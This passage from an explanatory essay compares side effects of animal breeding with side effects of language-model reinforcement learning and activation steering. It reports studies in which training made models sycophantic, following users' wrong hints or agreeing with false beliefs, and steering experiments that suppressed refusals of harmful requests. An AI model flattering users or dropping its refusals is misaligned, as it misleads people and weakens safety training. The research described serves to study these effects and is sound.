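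The 2003 revision raised that correlation to 0.15, and VanRaden and Seykora forecast a gain of one percentage point per decade. They expected slower progress in milk and protein as a result, but the revision also added calving traits, so fertility did not account for all of the slowdown.

Pregnancy rate in dairy herds has improved since 2000, only partly because of selection. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that the observed rate has risen more than the genetic one, which implies that better management, such as timed insemination, also helped. Nordic breeders have included fertility in their index since 1994, and the genetic trend for fertility in Holstein bulls has risen, according to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*. Selection can improve fertility even though its heritability is below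 5%, but progress is slow.

Jerseys did less well. Their genetic trend for pregnancy rate had fallen steadily since 1975, even though Guinan found that a trait often starts moving in the desired direction about six years after it enters an index. Jersey breeders also have their own index, so their record doesn't isolate the effect of USDA's index.

The weight on pregnancy rate has since gone up and down. A table in the farming magazine Ag Proud (2018) lists it as 9% in 2006, 11% in 2010 and 7% from 2014 to 2018, when two measures of conception rate together had another 3%. The current index gives pregnancy rate a weight of 2.6% for Holsteins and the conception rates a combined 3.0% (USDA, 2025). Under this index, USDA expects pregnancy rate to fall by 0.2 points per decade, while the conception rates of cows and heifers rise by more than 2 points each. "Fertility" is therefore several traits,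 and selection can improve some of them while another barely changes.

### Growth, legs and hearts in broiler chickens

Dutch broilers, chickens raised for meat, gained 21 grams a day in 1965 and 45 in 1996. Over the same period, the feed needed for each kilogram of growth fell from 2.32 kilograms to 1.83. Rauw and colleagues cite an estimate that genetic selection produced 85% to 90% of the increase in body weight.

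The researchers who made that estimate also compared a commercial strain from 1991 with chickens descended from a 1957 population that had bred at random. By 42 days of age, 9.7% of the modern birds had died, compared with 2.2% of the older strain. Tibial dyschondroplasia, a disorder of the cartilage in the shinbone, affected 47.5% of the modern birds and 1.2% of the older strain. After the first three weeks, most deaths in the modern strain involved sudden collapse, leg problems or ascites, a buildup of fluid in the abdomen. The two strains came from different populations, so some of these differences may predate 1957.

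Another experiment compared two lines selected for different traits that serve the same commercial purpose. One was selected for high weight at six weeks, the other for needing less feed per unit of growth. Severe dyschondroplasia, a leg disorder, affected 28% of males in the heavy line and 3% in the efficient line. Mortality was 7.4% in the heavy line and 2.0% in the efficient one.

Heart failure and ascites were common in fast-growing broilers that needed little feed. Ascites used to be a disease of high altitudes, where oxygen is scarce, but from about 1980 it also appeared in broilers at sea level. Faster growth requires more oxygen, but the hearts and lungs of fast-growing lines had become smaller relative to the body. Rauw and colleagues report the suggestion that the birds had begun to need more oxygen than their bodies could supply.

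Linear forecasts predict this kind of side effect poorly. Faster growth may cause little visible illness while the heart and lungs have spare capacity, but once that capacity is gone, each further increase in growth rate is more dangerous. Breeders at low altitude before 1980 would have seen too few cases of ascites to estimate its genetic correlation with growth. Heart size, which they could measure in every bird, might have given them more warning.

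Selecting chickens for weight also changed their appetite. In one light and one heavy line, researchers damaged the part of the brain that helps to stop hens from eating. Hens from the light line became obese, as expected, but hens from the heavy line did not, which suggests that selection had already impaired the mechanism. Newly hatched chicks from the light line could take in 150% more food than they chose to eat, while chicks from the heavy line were already eating as much as they could hold. Roberts suggests in *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals* that selecting mice for early growth similarly favors big eaters, which keep eating after their lean growth slows and become fat. In both species, selection seems to have raised weight partly by increasing appetite, which led to the side effects.

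Some side effects don't appear in production figures because breeders have worked around them. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured the hens during mating. Breeders switched entirely to artificial insemination and continued to select for weight.

### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known story of correlated change involves selection for a behavior. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness, and the experiment was still running under Lyudmila Trut almost 60 years later (Dugatkin 2018, *The silver fox domestication experiment*). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms and bred those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, the team saw white spots, floppy ears and curly tails within six generations, although nobody had selected for them.

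Dogs, pigs and other domestic animals often have similar features. Many biologists therefore took the foxes as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appears when people select animals for tameness. One proposed cause is pleiotropy in the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that contributes to many of these traits.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, object that the foxes were not wild to begin with. Their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders on Prince Edward Island had raised foxes since the 1880s and had selected them for unusual coats. A Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry in 1928. Photographs from the 1920s show a farm fox resting calmly in its owner's arms, and early Canadian sources also record white spots and floppy ears. Lord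 and colleagues then compared the frequencies of the traits in Belyaev's selected foxes and in unselected ones:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes | Known on the Canadian farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

A trait that existed before selection began can still increase as a correlated response. Selection works on variation a population already has, so a genetic correlation between tameness and white spots could have made the spots more common. The objection does refute the popular version of the story, in which ten generations of selection turned wild foxes into something like dogs and produced the traits from nothing.

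The frequencies are more informative, and the results differ by trait. Floppy ears were about equally rare in both groups. White spots and curled tails were much more common in the selected foxes, but this could have been due to chance. The foxes had passed through at least three bottlenecks (in Canada, on import to Russia and at the start of the experiment), and the frequency of a gene variant can change a lot by chance in a small population. Breeding several independent lines for tameness would help to show whether selection caused the difference, because chance would rarely change them all in the same direction.

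Lord and colleagues also asked whether tamer individuals within the selected population are more likely to have the other traits, but found no data on this for coats, ears or tails. In rats selected for tameness, white spotting and reduced fear were not inherited together. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* (2023) likewise found that a dog's pigmentation does not predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol.

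Lord and colleagues require a trait to appear or spread when selection for tameness begins, to be more common in the selected population, and to occur with tameness in individuals. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Wright and colleagues (2020) accept some of their points about the foxes' origins but consider these criteria too restrictive because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, also found the evaluation inadequate. Lord and colleagues replied to Wright's group in *Brain size does not rescue domestication syndrome*, maintaining that the data are still insufficient. In their reply to Zeder and Trut, they called the syndrome "an attractive hypothesis in need of evidence". *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) instead attributes the shared traits to changes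 in reproduction under domestication.

Even Lord and colleagues accept that selection changed the foxes' behavior. The selected foxes differ genetically from the unselected ones in how they develop socially as pups, and gene activity in their brains differs too. The best-supported side effect is a change in breeding. The breeding season was longer in 16% of the selected foxes, and an early study from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that foxes which became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. Chronic stress suppresses reproduction in captivity, and the unselected foxes had higher levels of stress hormones, so tameness itself may have changed the breeding season, without any gene that affects the two separately. There is much weaker evidence that selection for tameness also changed coats and tails, and almost none that it changed ears.

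### When the correlation does not predict the result

Experiments on the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* tested whether selection can separate traits that normally change together. Each wing has several eyespots, and a butterfly with one large eyespot usually has other large ones. Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002), in *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution*, selected some lines for a larger front eyespot and a smaller rear one on the forewing, and other lines for the reverse. Both sets of lines changed in the selected direction, even though the sizes of the two eyespots are positively correlated.

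Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment with color in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*. The proportions of color in two eyespots were correlated about as strongly as their sizes. Both eyespots changed color when the researchers selected them in the same direction, but the colors did not diverge at all under selection in opposite directions. The sizes again diverged when selected that way.

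The researchers attribute this to how the wing develops. The size of an eyespot depends on a chemical signal from its center, so a gene can change one signal without affecting the others. Its color depends on how the surrounding tissue responds to the signal, and that response is shared across the whole wing. A breeder could not have predicted from a table of correlations which pair of traits could be changed independently.

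### How long a forecast stays valid

Predictions over many generations also require the G matrix to stay roughly constant. Jones, Arnold and Bürger (2003), in *Stability of the G-Matrix*, summarize the field evidence. Populations of the same species often have very similar G matrices, as do some related species. Other comparisons found clear differences, especially between species or genera. Chance and environmental change can both alter G.

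Jones and colleagues then simulated populations of several hundred to a few thousand animals, with two traits that depended on the same 50 genes. Selection favored intermediate values of both traits for thousands of generations. The total genetic variance fluctuated in every case, and only a larger population made it steadier. The direction of G, the combination of traits with the most variance, could be much more stable. It changed least when mutations tended to affect both traits in a consistent way, or when selection favored particular combinations of them.

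*Evolution and Stability of the G-Matrix on a Landscape with a Moving Optimum* (Jones, Arnold and Bürger, 2004) reports a second set of simulations, in which the favored trait values shifted a little every generation. The direction of G became more stable if the population evolved in the direction that already had the most variance, and less stable if it evolved across that direction. Side effects could also persist. When the best value of one trait kept moving and that of the other stayed fixed, the second trait could remain away from its own best value for as long as the movement continued.

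The simulated selection was far gentler than a breeder's, but laboratory lines under strong selection also sometimes keep similar G matrices, which Jones and colleagues found surprising. G is less stable in small populations, where it can expand and shrink without any selection. In natural populations, the main combinations of traits often stay the same while the amount of variance in each changes. A breeder can therefore expect the direction of a side effect to last longer than its size, as it did in dairy cattle. Neither is certain over the long term, because selection may use up the variation behind a correlation or, as in the broilers, push an organ past its limit.

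## Reinforcement learning as selection among answers

Reinforcement learning changes a model by making some of its answers more common and others rarer, much as a breeder changes a population by choosing which animals reproduce. If we treat every possible answer to every prompt as a member of a population, an equation from evolutionary biology gives the exact change in any trait. George Price published the equation in 1970, and Soubki and colleagues derive it again for language models.

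### The Price equation for a model

Let Pr(x, a) be the probability of prompt x with the model's answer a before a training update. The update multiplies this probability by a factor ω(x, a), so an answer with ω = 2 becomes twice as likely. Because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the update, the average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, is 1.

The trait level before the update is the average score, E(s), where E stands for an average under the old probabilities. The update may also change the score of an answer, by an amount Δs. The new level is then E(ω(s + Δs)), and subtracting the old level gives

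ΔT = [E(ωs) − E(s)] + E(ωΔs)

Because E(ω) is 1, the part in brackets equals E(ωs) − E(ω)E(s), which is the definition of a covariance. The result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when the answers that gain probability tend to have high trait scores. The other part, the transmission term, covers changes in the scores themselves.

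Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a prompt, and the first two flatter the user.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | ω | Trait score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

E(ωs) is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.7, and E(s) is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.2. Flattery rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The calculation doesn't use the reward. The developer may have rewarded only correct answers, and the flattering ones may have been correct more often.

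The transmission term is zero when the score depends only on the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The term can be nonzero if the score measures the model's activations, since training can change how the model represents the same text. Replacing the judge model between the two measurements would have a similar effect. If the score of answer 1 fell from 1 to 0.5, the transmission term would be 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, and the measured trait would not change.

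Breeders have to account for transmission, because offspring don't inherit everything that made their parents stand out. If the chosen parents average 10 units above the population and heritability is 0.5, the selection term is 10 and the transmission term is −5, so the offspring average 5 units above the population. The breeder's equation is the Price equation with an added assumption about inheritance. For a trait that researchers score from text, the selection term is the whole response to selection, as if heritability were 1.

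### Three experiments

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for side effects that arise when training shifts probability between answers. They first produced it in an artificial setting, where they replaced the neural network with a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality and a yes-or-no trait, and only the quality affected its chance of earning a reward. They varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality and how common it was at the start. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

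The Price equation reproduced these changes, but this was almost guaranteed because the equation is an identity and the researchers could list every probability. The more informative result is that a trait changed even though it had no influence on reward. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the covariance has to be estimated from samples. In the artificial setting, 64 samples per update were enough to estimate the change to within about 0.005 of its true value.

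The next experiment used a real but very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions while a user suggested one of the four options. It was rewarded only for choosing the correct option. In different runs the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control condition had no suggestion. The researchers trained three models in each condition for 100 updates, then tested all of them on questions with wrong suggestions.

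Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, the hint had almost no influence at the end. A simple explanation is that copying the hint beats guessing among four options only if hints are right more than 25% of the time. The summed covariances matched the measured changes to within 0.033.

This experiment differs from the artificial one because copying a reliable hint earns rewards, so sycophancy was a means to the rewarded result and not just a correlate of it. The models had also learned that hints in their training data were reliable, which misled them when the hints were all wrong. That is a side effect of rewarding correctness, but it is quite different from flattering a user in conversation.

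In their last experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 of its internal features. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features. They chose the five features most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They measured the features at layer 12 and trained only later layers, so each feature's score for a given text stayed fixed and the transmission term was zero.

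Over 20 updates, the positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones fell. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy on the training problems kept improving. For the ten correlated features, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98.

The researchers then repeated the run with all layers free to change. The average size of transmission was now 55% of the observed change for the positively correlated features and 2% for the negatively correlated ones. One feature fell in all three runs although selection favored it. In the first run, selection contributed +0.10 over three updates and transmission contributed −0.15. These estimates depended heavily on a few samples, but fresh samples gave estimates with the same signs.

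### Why the equation is not a forecast

Calculating ω requires the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them. The close fits in their experiments confirm that sampling can estimate the terms accurately, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the changes.

Biologists have argued over the same limitation. Critics call the Price equation a tautology. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) replies that he had used that word himself, to mean that the equation expresses the same total change in another form. The equation is useful because it separates the change caused by selection from all other change. Following a population over many generations requires further assumptions, as it does in any model.

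In the experiment on internal features, each feature's correlation with reward before training usually predicted the direction of its change when the transmission term was zero. Predicting the size of the change requires a rule that connects the reward to ω.

### Forecasting from the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply such a rule for an idealized kind of training. Developers often reward high-scoring answers while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure. The starting model and the reward then determine ω in advance. For weak pressure, the change in a trait is approximately

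ΔT ≈ β Cov(s, r)

A trait becomes more common if answers that show it receive above-average rewards. For a yes-or-no trait at level p, the covariance between trait and reward equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. Suppose a model flatters in 30% of its answers, flattering answers score 0.5 points higher on average, and β is 0.2. Flattery should rise by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.021, to about 32%. With the same rewards, a model that flatters in 2% of its answers should change by only 0.2 percentage points. Because of the factor p(1 − p), which corresponds to 2q(1 − q) for a gene variant, selection has little effect on a trait that is almost absent or almost universal.

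Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreeing with a user's false belief. For each factual question in which the user expressed such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the others. The researchers had measured the reward differences beforehand on another model's answers, so those differences predicted the direction of the change. Choosing among answers doesn't alter the model's weights, so the test shows the effect of selection without the complications of training.

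The forecast can also fail under strong selection pressure, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can come to dominate even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Similarly, in animal breeding, the average parent is a poor predictor of the next generation if a few extreme animals produce most of the offspring.

Selection also requires that the model already produce a behavior at least occasionally. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models at different stages of training. Every base model, which had learned only to predict text, already shifted its answers toward a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Later training could strengthen or weaken this tendency but did not create it. The tendency to drop an answer when the user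 objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. Selection may have made this rare behavior common, or fine-tuning may have introduced it through example answers, which can show behavior the model does not already produce.

### A gradient counterpart of the G matrix

The forecast from rewards assumes that training can set each answer's probability freely, but training changes weights, and every weight affects many answers. A forecast that starts from the weights leads to a close counterpart of the G matrix. The derivation below is original and unpublished, although each step is standard calculus.

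The gradient of trait A, g_A, is a list with one number for each weight. Each number gives the rate at which the level of A rises as that weight increases. To raise A, training moves every weight in proportion to its number:

Δθ = η g_A

where Δθ lists the changes in the weights and η is the step size. If the step is small, the change in trait B is approximately the sum, over all weights, of B's rate for that weight times the weight's change. This sum is the dot product of g_B and Δθ, so

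ΔT_B ≈ η g_A · g_B

Trait A changes by η g_A · g_A, so the side effect on B per unit of change in A is (g_A · g_B) / (g_A · g_A). If training rewards something other than A, such as correct answers, the gradient of the average reward replaces g_A.

For example, a model with only two weights might have g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (1, −1), whose dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. With a step size of 0.01, a step along g_A raises A by 0.05 and B by 0.01, while a step along g_B raises B by 0.02 and A by 0.01. Equal step sizes give equal side effects, but the side effect per unit of change in the target is 0.2 when the target is A and 0.5 when it is B. The same distinction appeared in the breeding example with traits X and Y.

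For many traits, let K be the table of all these dot products, and let β now list how strongly training pushes each trait. The forecast is

ΔT ≈ ηKβ

This has the same form as Δz = Gβ, the Lande equation that breeders use. Like G, the table K is symmetric. The cosine of the angle between two gradients corresponds to the genetic correlation, and in the two-weight model it is about 0.32.

G and K are also built from similar terms. K is a sum over weights, and each weight contributes its effect on one trait times its effect on the other, much as a pleiotropic gene contributes to a genetic covariance. K does not have the factor 2q(1 − q) for the gene's variation in the population. Instead, the training algorithm determines how far each weight can move.

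Frank (2025) describes this difference in general terms in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He writes both natural selection and common learning algorithms as a force toward better performance multiplied by a matrix, called a metric, that determines how far the population or model moves in each direction. In biology the metric is the population's covariance matrix, whereas the designer of a learning algorithm can choose it. Plain gradient descent scales the gradient equally for every weight, while Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks, adjusts the step for each weight according to past gradients.

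This choice can change a side effect. Suppose the algorithm halves the step for the first weight in the two-weight model. Pushing A then changes the weights by 0.01 and 0.01 instead of 0.02 and 0.01, so B changes by 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0. The side effect disappears, although the model and the traits are the same. A forecast based on a table of gradients can therefore be wrong if it ignores the training algorithm.

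Several published results use the same first-order reasoning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) draws on a formula by Ren and Sutherland for how training on one example changes the model's prediction for another. The central part of the formula, the neural tangent kernel, consists of dot products between the gradients of the model's outputs. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how a single training example changes a score for aligned behavior. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that two examples influence each other equally over one step.

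The table describes fine-tuning on sample answers less well. Fine-tuning follows the gradient that makes those particular answers more likely, which may point in a different direction from the gradient of the trait they illustrate. If it does, side effects between traits need not be symmetric. This may be one reason Hunter and colleagues found side effects much less symmetric under fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning.

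### How well gradients forecast side effects

The most direct test is Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which small models wrote lists of invented words or numbers and a judge model scored them. A prompt or earlier training had made the judge favor one animal, such as elephants. The small model saw no text from the judge and trained only on the scores. Each pair of runs used judges that favored different animals. In 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, animals and type of list, the small model's own preference shifted detectably toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on the paper's scale changes the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7%.

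Kim and Choi write the first update as a covariance between the judge's scores and how much a move toward the animal preference would raise each answer's probability. They could measure this covariance before training. When they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the shift in preference disappeared, as the covariance implies.

The alignment predicted the direction of the shift fairly well, since the combinations with the weakest alignment showed no shift, but it predicted the size less well. In one set of runs with the same small model and the same kind of list, elephant–tiger had an alignment of 0.245 and no detectable shift, while sloth–lemur had an alignment of only 0.064 and the largest shift in the set. Kim and Choi say that their expression is a diagnostic for only the first step of training. Adam rescales the gradients, and in some runs the alignment reversed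 during training.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared the weight changes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. Supervised fine-tuning on one subject raised its score by an average of 4.0 points but lowered the others by 5.1. Reinforcement learning raised the target subject by 6.8 points and the others by 2.3. The weight changes for different subjects overlapped considerably after fine-tuning (cosines of about 0.1 or more in absolute value) and hardly at all after reinforcement learning (around 0.00001).

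Part of their explanation is that the type of reinforcement learning they used scores each answer relative to others for the same question. These scores add up to zero, so only the differences between good and bad answers drive the update. Any gradient the answers share cancels out, which doesn't happen in fine-tuning.

However, the accuracy figures don't quite support the conclusion that nearly perpendicular updates leave other abilities unchanged. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, more than half the gain from training on science itself, even though the two updates barely overlapped. Forecasts of side effects should instead use the overlap between one update and the gradient of another trait. This is not the same as the overlap between two final weight changes, each of which results from many rescaled steps.

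Experimental evidence also suggests that the gradient along a trait's direction matters but doesn't explain everything. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained a model on malicious answers and controlled the part of the gradient that pointed along the "evil" direction in its activations. Forcing that part to be positive or negative changed how malicious the model became, as expected. But when they removed it, one method of protecting the model became weaker and another still worked, so other parts of the gradient must also contribute.

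### How long the table stays valid

A forecast over many updates requires a stable K, just as a breeder's forecast over several generations requires a stable G. The published evidence that K is stable is mixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the neural tangent kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine above 0.99 between its initial and later forms. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes the similarity between examples as fairly stable, while the errors that drive learning gradually change. But *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) recalculates the cosines between training subjects at regular intervals because the subjects' gradients keep changing during training.

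K would change even if the kernel were perfectly stable, because a trait's gradient also depends on which answers the model currently gives. Once a model follows nearly every hint, its answers hardly vary in whether they follow hints, so the gradient of hint-following shrinks toward zero. Side effects that were large at the start can then level off, as most of the internal features did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment.

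A dot product of zero does not guarantee safety either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyzes fine-tuning that initially has no first-order effect on a protected skill. As the weights change, the gradient changes direction, and this curvature can steer training toward the weights the skill depends on. Something similar happened in Bohren and colleagues' simulations, which also started from a covariance of zero. They advise re-estimating the covariance repeatedly, and the equivalent here is to recalculate K during training. This would take a lot of computation for a large model, but developers would only need the gradients of the traits they care about.

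### Is training like breeding?

The Price equation applies exactly to answers, as it does to chickens, because it requires only a set of items, their frequencies before and after selection, and a score for each. The Lande equation applies only as an approximation for small steps, and some of the biology behind it has no counterpart in a language model.

The most important difference from animal breeding is that a model's answers all depend on the same weights, whereas each animal has its own genes, and choosing one animal as a parent leaves the genes of the others unchanged. In Soubki and colleagues' artificial table, an update for one prompt did not affect any other prompt. In the hint experiment, however, training on some questions changed the model's answers to others it had not been trained on. The Price equation still holds there, but an answer can become more likely without being rewarded,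 because it shares weights with answers that were. A table of gradients can capture this spillover, at least over a small step, but a covariance between trait and reward can't.

Gradients also differ from random variation. A breeder has to wait for useful combinations of genes to appear, but a training algorithm calculates which way to move each weight. Chance still matters in reinforcement learning because the model samples its answers at random and can learn only from those it samples. In Soubki and colleagues' experiments, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight answers earn the same reward, just as selection has no effect in a population where every animal leaves the same number of offspring. Recombination has no clear equivalent in training, so there is no reason to expect a chance association between two of a model's traits to fade over time as linkage disequilibrium does.

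In online debates about AI safety, people use the breeding analogy to argue about the broader question of whether training can give an AI the goals its developers intend. Pessimists often compare training with natural selection, pointing out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans invented contraception. Others reply that selective breeding is a better comparison because developers, like breeders, choose both the environment and the behavior they reward. Their favorite example is dogs, since breeders selected them for life with people and most are friendly companions.

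Some objections to this comparison give reasons for optimism. Gradient descent makes finer adjustments than breeding, and a language model can represent ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genes encode. However, a model that understands an idea may not act on it. Another objection is that learning in the human brain resembles AI training more closely than breeding does, although developers can choose what a model is rewarded for and people can't choose what their brains find rewarding. Critics also point out that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior very broadly, and a similar effect is hard to find in animals or people. Good behavior in dogs is also weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act.

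Breeding seems a better comparison than natural selection, because a developer chooses the reward. But dogs are a cherry-picked example. Poultry breeders also chose exactly what to select for, and their birds developed leg disorders and heart failure. Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct arithmetic, and some of their models learned to follow wrong hints. Choosing the reward gives a developer control over the target trait, but much less control over the traits that change with it.

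## How steering one behavior changes others

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so researchers can steer one trait, score all the others, then remove the steering and repeat with the next trait. This makes side effects fairly easy to measure.

### Finding a direction and applying it

The usual steering direction for a trait is the difference between the model's average activations on examples with the trait and on examples without it, often at the last token:

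d = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose the activations are two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for warm answers and (1, 1) for blunt ones. The difference is (2, 0), which researchers usually rescale to length 1, so d = (1, 0). The table shows three ways to apply d when the model's current activations are h = (2, 5).

| Operation | What happens to the part of h along d | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Add d with strength 2 | It rises by 2 | (4, 5) |
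| Remove d | It becomes 0 | (0, 5) |
| Reset d | It takes its average value in blunt answers, which is 1 | (1, 5) |

The same method works for other traits, including stated confidence. It requires two sets of examples that differ only in the trait. If the warm answers are also longer than the blunt ones, d will point partly toward length, and steering with it will lengthen the model's answers. Warmth and length would then seem to be linked inside the model, even though the link came from the examples.

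### Side effects across nine groups of behaviors

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods, mainly on three small models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of the methods use the difference between average activations as a direction, which CAA adds, DIM removes and ACE resets. PCA adds the direction along which activations vary most, and LAT adds the direction along which the differences between random pairs of activations vary most. For each method, the researchers tried many layers and strengths and kept the combination that changed the target behavior most.

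They steered the models toward less hallucination (false or unsupported statements), less social bias and fewer refusals of harmful requests. They reduced refusals in order to test how robust the models' safety training is. They did not try to increase refusals, because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse harmless requests too.

After each push they scored nine groups of behaviors. Refusal is one group, and hallucination and bias count as two each. The other four are:

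- social behaviors, which include sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, posing as a person and encouraging users to keep talking
- reasoning, which covers science questions and long documents
- epistemic integrity, which means rejecting popular misconceptions and rephrasing a user's opinion without changing it
- normative judgment, which covers moral dilemmas and political opinions

The benchmark has two main metrics. If y is a score before steering and y′ the score afterward, with 1 as a perfect score, then

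Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

over the target's data sets. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 closes half the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. The metric for side effects, which Siu and colleagues call entanglement, is

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

over all the data sets outside the target group. Squaring prevents rises and falls from canceling out and gives large changes extra weight. Four changes of 10 points give a score of 10, and so does one change of 20 points alongside three zeros. The score is not divided by the change in the target, so a stronger push will usually have a higher one.

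The table gives the side effects in percentage points, averaged over methods and models. It leaves out political opinions, for which no direction counts as an improvement.

| Behavior measured | Push on refusal | Push on hallucination | Push on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | (target) | 2.2 |
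| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | (target) |
| Refusal | (target) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Suppressing refusal had the largest side effects. Social behaviors changed most, and nearly all of that change was for the worse. The most extreme change in the benchmark was a 76% deterioration in a social behavior. However, most of the change in epistemic integrity after refusal suppression was an improvement. Across the whole benchmark, 515 changes were harmful and 343 were beneficial. The harmful changes were larger on average and accounted for 84% of the sum of squared changes.

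Steering refusal changed bias by 2.8 points, while steering bias changed refusal by only 0.7. This doesn't show that the link between them is asymmetric, because the two steering effects differed greatly in strength. The best methods closed more than half the gap for refusal on two of the three models, but no method closed more than 20% of the gap for bias.

The direction of a side effect could also depend on the model. Reducing hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%. Even within one model, two methods with the same target could have opposite side effects. When used to reduce extrinsic hallucination (claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supports) in Llama, PCA also made the model contradict the prompt less often, while CAA made it do so more often. A forecast of side effects therefore has to specify the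 steering vector and the model, not just the target behavior.

Traits that seem related also did not always improve together. In a further experiment, Siu and colleagues steered the models toward better moral judgment, which improved by up to 21% in Llama. Two of the methods that improved it also made Llama more biased.

The figures for social behaviors are the least precise. Each behavior had about 110 prompts, and a judge model scored answers cut off after 64 tokens. The judge's agreement with human raters was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the judge of refusals. Small samples also inflate a score based on squared changes, because random increases and decreases don't cancel out once squared. If steering altered 20% of the judge's verdicts at random, half for the better, a set of 110 prompts would typically show a change of about 4 points. Chance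 could explain much of the 3.7 and 4.2 in the table, but not the 12.9, which was almost entirely in one direction.

### Why reasoning barely moved

Siu and colleagues measured how stable reasoning was. The only explanation they suggested for their result was that long documents may differ too much from the short examples used to make the steering vectors.

The tests may be part of the reason. The models had to pick an option immediately, without working through the problem, so the results don't show whether steering would disrupt a long chain of reasoning. Some scores also had little room to fall. On the four-option questions about long documents, two of the four models tested scored 26% before any steering, about what guessing would achieve.

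The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because suppressing refusal moved scores on the moral dilemmas by 9.7 points, and those are also multiple choice. Another possible explanation is that the contrasting examples differed in harmfulness, truth or prejudice but hardly at all in difficulty, so the resulting directions may have had little to do with how a model answers a science question.

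### Filtering and gating

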